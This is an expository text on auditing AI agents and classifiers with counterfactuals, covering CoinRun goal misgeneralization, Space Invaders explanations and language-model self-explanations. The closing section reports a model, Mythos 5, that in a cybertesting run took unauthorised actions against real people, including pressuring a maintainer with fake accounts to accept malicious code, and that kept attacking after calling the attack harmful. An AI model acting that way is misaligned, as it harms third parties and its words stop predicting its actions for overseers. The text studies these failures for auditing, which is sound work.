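CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

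Success rates hide much of this failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. But a program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent had the coin in plain view behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

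In the terms of the fourfold table for the knee classifier, this is excessive invariance. If two levels differ only in whether the coin is at the far right or halfway along, the intended goal requires different behaviour in each, but the agent runs to the end in both.

The network also contains a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. Langosco and colleagues gave it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, which is excessive invariance again. The estimate was also much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, even without a coin, which is oversensitivity because the wall there has no value of its own.

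### Somebody has to move the coin

Ordinary test levels could not have exposed the wrong goal. When the coin lies beside the wall, an agent earns the full reward whether it goes for the coin, goes for the wall or just goes right. Similarly, three rules gave the same labels to two typical knees. The researchers had to build a level that never appeared in training, much as an auditor needs a healthy knee with a tag.

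Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing it, but the agent's behaviour still fitted two other goals, reaching the end wall and going right. Langosco and colleagues separated these by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it had learned to go right. In the episode they illustrate, the critic's estimate of future reward peaked just before the wall. The policy and the critic, two parts of one network, had learned different wrong goals, which moving the coin alone would not have revealed.

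People devised these tests to look for this kind of failure. The paper credits one of its authors, Lee Sharkey, with the CoinRun demonstration. Another test, in which a mouse learns to run to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese, follows a proposal by Evan Hubinger. A third, first suggested by Matthew Barnett, rewards an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

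A small change to the training levels can correct the wrong goal, but somebody must first suspect that the position of the coin or cheese matters. Goal generalization in CoinRun improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it during training.

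### Letting a program choose the levels

A program can take over part of the search. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, train an agent against an adversary that picks the levels with the highest *regret*:

regret = (reward the best possible agent would get) − (reward this agent gets)

Suppose the cheese lies in the corner in 99% of mazes and reaching it gives a reward of 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change. Its regret is 0 in the common mazes and 1 in the rare ones. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore choose only the rare mazes, where the mouse earns nothing until it learns to look for the cheese.

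The paper proves that an agent within ε of the best possible score against such an adversary is also within ε of the highest expected reward on any mixture of the available levels. Ordinary training does not guarantee this when the revealing levels make up a share of ε or less. In experiments, existing regret-based methods misgeneralized less than training on randomly drawn levels, but they still misgeneralized in some cases.

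An auditor can use the adversary without knowing the wrong goal in advance. But the adversary needs a reliable reward signal in the unusual levels, so someone must already be able to specify the right behaviour there. It can also choose only among levels that the designer has made possible. For example, it can't move the coin if the game's code fixes it beside the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the levels to train the agent, but a person could presumably also inspect them to see where the agent fails.

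Researchers can also test every combination of a few features. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents a second time with a different object. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

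To check whether the choices added up to anything like a goal, they gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the choices as

P(agent prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations their training had not covered. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so a test based only on the latest training could miss some of what the agent pursues.

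Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Evidently, an auditor can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will pick up. Testing all pairs avoids the need for such a rule, but only for the features tested. Brown and Young varied colour and shape, so their tests would not reveal an agent that preferred a particular corner.

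Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that owns the method, use examples to let a person choose the agent's goal. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and formed two hypotheses about what training had rewarded. It can then show a person one picture for each hypothesis, and the person picks the one that shows success. With the right hypothesis selected and some further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses. The choice is easy because the pictures show situations where the two goals differ, but again the researchers had supplied the levels with moved coins.

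An engineer can also make the agent readable instead of using examples. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of goal misgeneralization in an agent whose policy is a decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. If the tree is small, someone can read it and look for a branch that depends on the goal's position. If there were none, that would be a warning before anyone built a new level.

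### An agent that could not see its own ship

A program can alter a single frame of a game, rather than build a whole level, to make the agent choose a different action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such altered frames help people find a flawed agent. The game was Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching aliens and shelters behind barriers.

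Their generator works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. In training, another network tries to work out the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent it. The numbers should then describe only what doesn't affect the action.
2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to draw whatever does affect the action.
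3. To make a counterfactual, the program starts from the agent's internal representation of the frame, z, converted to a form in which small steps should correspond to realistic game states. It looks for a nearby point z* where the agent would probably take the new action a′, by minimizing ‖z* − z‖² + log(1 − P(a′ at z*)).
4. The generator redraws the frame from the original 16 numbers and the action probabilities at z*.

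The flawed agent had learned to play with its own ship masked out of the picture. The researchers chose this flaw because it was hard to notice, and the agent scored about as well as the normal one. Other flaws were easier to notice. An agent that saw only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets hid under the barriers most of the time.

Sixty people who were not machine-learning experts took part, in two groups of 30. They played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one had a malfunction and which of four objects it couldn't see. They then looked at 20 frames, each with a counterfactual and coloured highlights marking the differences, and ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their ticks and answered the same two questions again.

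One group saw generated counterfactuals. The other saw real frames that the program picked from 25 million recorded ones. It chose the frame that the agent represented most similarly to the original, among those in which the agent had acted differently.

| | Generated counterfactuals | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent, before | 57% | 63% |
| Found the flawed agent, after | 90% | 47% |
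| Named the specific flaw, before | 0% | 0% |
| Named the specific flaw, after | 60% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and 17% is barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing both answers. Still, real frames clearly didn't help the way generated ones did. Because both groups followed the same procedure, extra time to think can't explain the first group's improvement.

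The real frames were realistic, but they often differed from the original in many ways at once. Some had extra aliens, and some came from a game that had just restarted. They did not meet the second premise, that an example isolates what matters. At least one also showed the flawed agent's ship in a new place, which concealed the flaw, whereas the generated counterfactuals never moved that ship.

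The task was easier than a real audit because participants knew that one agent was faulty and chose the flaw from a list of four. The researchers also set a parameter that makes changes more visible twice as high for the flawed agent as for most agents, which may have caused some of the contrast between the two sets of pictures.

### Pictures that exposed the flaw without changing the action

A later test makes this success more surprising. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) fed counterfactuals made by Olson's method back to the agents, which took the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time. The test repeated one frame four times, whereas the agents normally see four successive frames, and this might have lowered the figure. But a rival method reached 46% to 70% under the same conditions. The training of Olson's generator includes no direct check that the agent will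 take the new action when it sees the finished picture.

Most of these pictures were therefore probably not counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues suggest that the pictures still exposed the flaw because the method is good at separating what affects the action from what doesn't. Participants only had to notice which object never changed.

This clue can mislead, because counterfactuals may leave a feature unchanged even though the model uses it, as some did with the joint in the knee X-rays. When counterfactuals leave an object unchanged, the auditor has good reason to suspect that the agent ignores it, but should then move the object to see whether the agent reacts.

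### Blindness and wrong goals

An agent that can't see its ship and an agent that runs past the coin are both excessively invariant, since each ignores something that should affect its behaviour. So with the CoinRun agent too, a viewer who saw that the counterfactuals never moved the coin might rightly suspect that the agent ignores it. But a generator trained only on the original levels might add or remove the coin and the wall together, and the viewer would then think that the agent responds to the coin.

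The two flaws also differ in ways that matter for an audit. The Space Invaders agent still played for points, as its makers intended, but with less information. The CoinRun agent had the coin in its input but pursued something else. An auditor who finds that it ignores the coin must still find out what it pursues instead. Two agents can even attend to the same object but have opposite goals, with one chasing ghosts and the other fleeing from them. The same objects then change for both agents, and only the direction of the change distinguishes them.

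However, wrong goals are sometimes easier to see. Anyone watching the CoinRun agent run past a coin can tell that something is wrong, but most people who watched the agent that couldn't see its ship could not say what was wrong.

### Pacman, a dragon and car crashes

Three later studies gave people harder tasks. Huber and colleagues trained Pacman agents with different rewards: one for the normal score, in which eating blue ghosts is worth most, one for eating power pills, and one for surviving. Their generator learns to redraw a frame in the style of frames where the agent takes a different action. Participants saw five situations for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to it. They also chose which agent should play for them if they wanted points, and which if they wanted a long game.

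In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) object that a state can look similar to the present one and still be hard to reach. Their program searches a tree of possible action sequences for a state in which the agent would act differently. It favours states that are a few steps away, that the agent is likely to reach, and in which it will probably still take the new action despite chance events. In the user study, agents in a small grid had to shoot a dragon. Participants learned from ten situations with counterfactuals, then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without counterfactuals.

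*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) explains failures by finding changes to earlier actions that would have prevented them. After a simulated car crash, an evolutionary algorithm searches for such changes to the last five actions. Sixty participants studied ten crashes. Half saw which action to change and what to do instead, and the others saw only which action to change. All participants then diagnosed nine new crashes without explanations.

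| Method | Task | Comparison group | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Pick the object that matters to each of three agents | 0.8 correct (no counterfactuals) | 1.65 correct |
| GANterfactual-RL | Choose an agent for a purpose | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| RACCER | Predict the next action | 70.94% (GANterfactual-RL) | 76.19% |
| RACCER | Choose an agent for a purpose | 58.62% (GANterfactual-RL) | 53.17% |
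| ACTER | Identify the action to change | 42.22% (no alternative action shown) | 42.59% |
| ACTER | Correct the failure | 18.5% (no alternative action shown) | 17.03% |

The first result may be somewhat inflated. The researchers excluded some participants, including those who never looked at a counterfactual. This left 23 of 30 in the group with their method but all 30 in the group without counterfactuals, so the remaining 23 may have been more careful. RACCER's advantage in prediction was significant but small, and the study had no group without explanations.

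Counterfactuals helped most when a single fact explained the agent's behavior throughout. In Space Invaders, every picture of the flawed agent contained the same clue, and participants could use ten of them. Identifying the object that matters to a Pacman agent is a similar task, because the same object matters throughout the game.

A person may understand two agents and still choose the wrong one for a purpose, because the choice also requires knowledge of the game. Huber and colleagues point out that people often expect the Pacman agent that survives longest to score the most, although an aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts.

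Gajcin and Dusparic explain the result by saying that the crashes were harder, because participants had to reason about a chain of actions and other cars. Each test crash also had only one remedy, and what prevents one crash may not prevent the next, so participants may have learned little they could reuse. The comparison was demanding too, since both groups had learned which actions to change. Even so, people who saw the full counterfactuals became significantly more confident in their understanding without diagnosing failures any better, which in an audit could be worse than having no explanation.

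None of these studies asked people to discover an unintended goal. RACCER would be poorly suited to revealing one in CoinRun, because it is limited to states the agent can reach by playing, and no action moves the coin.

### Explaining a learned reward function

Engineers often can't write down a reward for what they want, so they train a separate model to infer one from people's judgements or demonstrations. If the inferred reward is wrong, an agent trained on it may pursue the wrong goal. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains such a model with pairs of short action sequences that start from the same state. The viewer sees the average reward the model gives each sequence. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the viewer can guess that the model penalizes swerving.

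The program scores each pair on six criteria. Five adapt the usual properties of counterfactuals: validity (here, a large difference between the two rewards), proximity, diversity, sparsity (here, short sequences) and realism, which the program estimates by how much more the alternative earns than the original. The sixth gives higher scores to sequences that start where the agent strongly favours some actions over others. A tree search looks for the alternative with the best weighted total.

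Wehner and colleagues tested this on a reward model learned from demonstrations in a small grid, where a player rescues people from a burning building. They gave the explanations to a neural network that stood in for a human viewer. The network learned from 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features such as the average distance from an object, and then predicted the rewards of new sequences. The correlation between its predictions and the reward model's true outputs was at most 0.60. The network learned much more from pairs produced by the tree search than from random ones, and validity was the criterion most closely linked to its success.

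This shows that the pairs contain usable information about the reward model, but not that a person could extract it. A network can learn from 800 examples and 46 features at once, while a person might look at only ten pairs. The researchers also chose the features themselves and studied only one reward model in one environment.

Counterfactual trajectories change the agent's actions but not the level. Suppose a reward model for CoinRun has learned to reward reaching the wall at the end of the level. In a training level, the program might compare running to the end with stopping halfway, and the model would give running to the end a higher reward. A viewer would think this was right, since the coin is at the end too. In a level with the coin halfway along, the same comparison would show the model giving a higher reward for running past the coin than for stopping at it.

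## Counterfactual texts and language models

A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't gradually change "The film was good" into "The film was bad". To produce a counterfactual text, it has to replace, insert or delete whole words, and there are too many combinations to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 5 million ways to replace one word of a 100-word text and more than 12 trillion ways to replace two.

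It also isn't obvious which edit is the smallest. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use two measures. The first is

closeness = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

where the edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Counted in words, changing "The film was good" to "The movie was good" gives a closeness of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, while "The film was not good" gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. By this measure, reversing the verdict is a smaller change than swapping a synonym. The second measure uses a separate network to convert both texts into vectors and compares those, so the result depends on what that network treats as similar.

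Text does have one advantage over images. A viewer can read every change, so a flip can't come from noise too faint to see.

### Pairs that people edited

Before language models could write good counterfactuals, researchers paid people to write them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. One worker changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, and another put words of praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm.

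These edits change the intended label whether or not the model's prediction changes, so they can expose excessive invariance, which ordinary counterfactuals can't. A network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. So in at least 23.6% of the pairs, it got the original right and the rewritten version wrong, which, with only two labels, means it gave both versions the same label.

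Training on both versions raised the network's accuracy to 81.7% on original reviews and 92.0% on rewritten ones. A film's genre no longer predicted the review's verdict, because most edits reversed the verdict without changing the genre. Even when trained only on the originals, BERT classified the rewritten reviews more accurately than the network did.

People disagreed about which words to change. Two workers' edits to the same review overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. A human edit therefore shows one way to reverse a review, but a smaller edit might also work.

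Many studies of text classifiers use a task called natural language inference. The input is two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023), in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, built a dashboard for this task that starts from counterexamples already in the data. It picks sentence pairs that are hard for a classifier although people largely agree on the label, and shows them beside similar pairs with a different label. In one case, the classifier predicted that "a woman, man, and two children" implies "a family". The researchers found such patterns while using the dashboard themselves, so it is unclear whether other people would spot them.

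### Rewriting until the prediction flips

A language model can edit texts much faster than people can, but its first attempt often fails to flip a classifier's prediction. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, let it try again. Their method, iFlip, has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the text to get a chosen new label from the classifier.
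2. The program runs the classifier on the result and stops if the prediction is now the chosen label.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback and revises its attempt, up to a fixed number of times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words that influenced it most, or a written critique by the language model itself.

The table shows how often the methods flipped BERT's prediction when Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, did the writing.

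| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, premise edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three earlier methods | 92.4% | 63.6% | 40.2% |
| iFlip with written critiques | 99.6% | 90.0% | 56.6% |

On news articles, iFlip's texts were less similar to the originals (0.53) than those from two of the earlier methods (0.69 and 0.71). Wang and colleagues found it essential to stop editing as soon as the prediction flips, because further edits can undo the flip. Three people rated iFlip's counterfactuals above those of two other methods, but only on ten news articles.

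A high flip rate isn't enough for an auditor, who needs false counterfactuals, in which the edit leaves the intended label alone.

### Removing a suspected shortcut

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use edits of this kind to test classifiers for specific shortcuts. Their program works in four stages:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for "not" or "never" in the hypothesis.
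2. **Filter.** The program runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of it.
3. **Test.** The program first looks at texts that have the pattern but a different correct label, to see whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the label.
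4. **Repair.** The program uses the same code to build balanced groups of training texts, and retrains the classifier on them.

The test measures the average of

Δp = P(associated label, given the edited text) − P(associated label, given the original text)

The program counts a pattern as used if removing it lowers the probability by more than a small threshold and the drop is statistically significant.

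For natural language inference, the program selected ten of the language model's 625 suggestions. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a successor with more thorough training, used six. Reducing the number of words shared by the premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label, a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis, failed the test for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. This is true in general, but removing the pattern still lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

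The program tested 13 patterns in film reviews, all of them sentiment words such as "superb" and "stupid", and found that BERT used none of them. The researchers expected this, because such words are part of what the task measures. But this kind of edit could hardly have given a different result, because a language model that removes "superb" and keeps the review positive has to praise the film in other words, and the classifier can respond to those.

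For toxic comments, both classifiers used all ten selected patterns. Six of these contained names of groups, such as religions or ethnicities, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. These figures overstate the effect of each pattern, because the program removed patterns that occurred together. The program also listed insults such as "idiot" as a shortcut, although insults seem central to what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which patterns are spurious.

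In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. Retraining raised BERT's accuracy on the worst-classified group of comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% earlier researchers achieved with groups labelled by hand.

The program can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes most features of topic and style. It would also have trouble detecting a shortcut as perfect as the hospital tag in the two original clinics. No healthy knee has a tag, so the first check in the test stage would have no cases to examine. An optional filter would also discard the tag, because a feature of every arthritic knee looks like part of the definition of arthritis. The removal test would work well, though, because erasing the tag from the arthritic knee (0.6, 0.5) lowers its score from 0.6 to −0.4, and the model then labels it healthy.

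### Unreadable prompts

The text equivalent of a metamer is a different prompt that produces the same behaviour. NOMATTERXAI found different texts with the same predicted class, but they were still readable. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Have Evil Twins*, searched for strings that look like gibberish but make a language model respond much as it does to a readable prompt. They measured the mismatch between a prompt p and its twin q as

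average of log[P(r given p) / P(r given q)], over responses r that the model gives to p

The mismatch is zero if each response is as likely under one prompt as under the other. If the model answers "yes" to the readable prompt p 80% of the time and to its twin 70% of the time, and otherwise answers "no", the mismatch is about 0.026. To find a twin, a program collects responses to p and then changes the twin piece by piece to make those responses more likely.

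Many twins also work on other language models, whereas most late-stage metamers of standard image networks worked only on the network they came from. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), Duan, Zhao and colleagues found that models trained on unreadable versions of instructions did about as well as models trained on readable ones. Their analysis suggests that models pick out the meaningful words and infer the rest from context.

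The model's response to an unreadable prompt is hard to call a mistake, as is its response to a metamer that looks like noise. But a person who screens prompts for harmful requests could easily let an unreadable one through.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactuals

A language model that classifies inputs can also write counterfactuals for its own predictions. Researchers can check whether these counterfactuals are minimal only if they know where the model's decision boundary is. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses three small tables, each containing every combination of values for two to four features. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each table has between 1,600 and 1,936 rows, so the researchers could get a model's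 prediction for every row and find the nearest row with a different prediction.

They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by its range and averaging over the features. Suppose a language model followed the knee classifier's rule on written descriptions, with joint and tag in steps of 0.1, giving a table of 121 rows. For the healthy knee (0.2, 0), the nearest flip is (0.2, 0.4), at a distance of 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. If the model suggested (1, 1), its answer would be valid but 0.7 farther away than the nearest flip. If it suggested (0.5, 0), its answer would be invalid, because that knee scores −0.5, and would mislead the doctor into thinking that the model followed the intended rule.

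Mayne and colleagues tested seven models in two ways. They first asked for any counterfactual, then, in a separate continuation, for the smallest one. They checked each answer by giving it to the model in a new conversation. OpenAI's o3 shows the general pattern:

| o3's counterfactuals | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change: valid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any change: average excess distance | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
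| Any change: exactly minimal | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest change: average excess distance, if valid | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Smallest change: exactly minimal | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

The valid answers were often trivial. When o3 had to make a house expensive, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the table, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such a choice doesn't show where the boundary lies or which feature matters most.

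When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income table fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tables, 15% of answers were exactly minimal, up from 3%, and no model exceeded 32% on any table.

The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the trade-off. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same trade-off under three other distance measures and 20 rewordings of each request. Its boundary was also stable, since 91.4% of its invalid answers on the income table stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, because o3 always identified the closest of four houses in a separate test.

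The models may not have been describing their own behaviour. In 30 samples of written reasoning by a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its own answer, and it often referred to the boundary of an external model. Explicit instructions to predict its own behaviour raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. If a language model answers from its general knowledge of houses or knees, its counterfactuals will tend to describe the intended concept, and an auditor will miss where the model's behaviour differs from that concept.

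Larger models may be better at writing counterfactuals that flip their own predictions. The newer study, by Kalyvas and colleagues, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and natural language inference. Each doubling in size went with an increase of 12 percentage points in the share of counterfactuals that flipped the model's prediction. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between general ability and success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and they required each counterfactual to be the smallest edit that would flip the prediction. Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how close each edit was to the original, because nobody can look up the smallest such edit for an ordinary film review. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

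Larger models also changed more of the words that people had marked as evidence for the label. Kalyvas and colleagues treat this as a strength, but auditors should be careful with the measure. If a model relied on a spurious word that people had not marked, a faithful counterfactual would change that word and score lower. The risk appears in their own results, where telling models to identify the key evidence before editing made the edits smaller and closer to people's judgement, but less likely to flip the prediction.

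### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation can help even if it isn't a minimal counterfactual. Researchers test this through counterfactual simulatability, as Hase and Bansal did, but with a related question as the edited input. In the procedure that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out, a predictor guesses the model's answer to that question twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation's value is

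accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The predictor is often another language model, which might assume that the model it is predicting answers correctly, as people do when they project their beliefs. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) therefore includes a warning in the predictor's instructions that the model makes mistakes.

Results from 2026 conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations by frontier models helped to predict the models' behaviour in seven domains, and that models had an advantage in explaining themselves. It also describes the results of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) as positive. That study tested both people and language models as predictors.

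*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether models' explanations help predict their unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, did not improve the accuracy of five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Auditors most need to understand mistakes and odd behaviour, so this result matters more for an audit than success on ordinary questions.

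The choice of new questions also matters. A person who believes a false explanation can still predict every answer correctly if that explanation and the model's real rule give the same answers to all the questions, as with X-rays from the two original clinics.

### Replaying a scenario with different facts

Researchers can also treat a whole situation as the input, changing some facts and watching what an agent does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in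 the most serious case, fake accounts pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code. No real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have attacked only because it took them for simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of its earlier steps. They made up to 16 edits to this summary to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They kept the task the same and used a simulator without internet access to supply the results of the model's actions. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

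With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its attack rate did not change, and it attacked in every observed run with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is excessive invariance, because the change in facts should have changed the model's actions but did not. The model probably had a concept of harm to real people, since it could apply that concept when asked directly, but its answers did not predict its actions. Researchers had seen a similar split in a case of goal misgeneralization, where two parts of one agent had learned different goals.

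The facts may have influenced the model even though the rate did not change. If every run ends in an attack, the tendency to attack could weaken considerably before any run ended differently, just as a semifactual moves towards the boundary without crossing it. The instruction not to attack had a large effect, but the researchers added it to the 16 edits, so its effect alone is unknown.

The replays also don't show whether the model disregarded the harm or discounted the evidence for it. Mythos 5 often argued on invalid grounds that the maintainer was simulated, for example because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. If the model discounted the evidence, the fault would lie in how it judged the situation while working, and its concept of harm could be sound. All the replays were simulations of one cybersecurity task, so they don't show how the model would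 treat people in other kinds of work.

Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This result depended partly on which question the models were asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.
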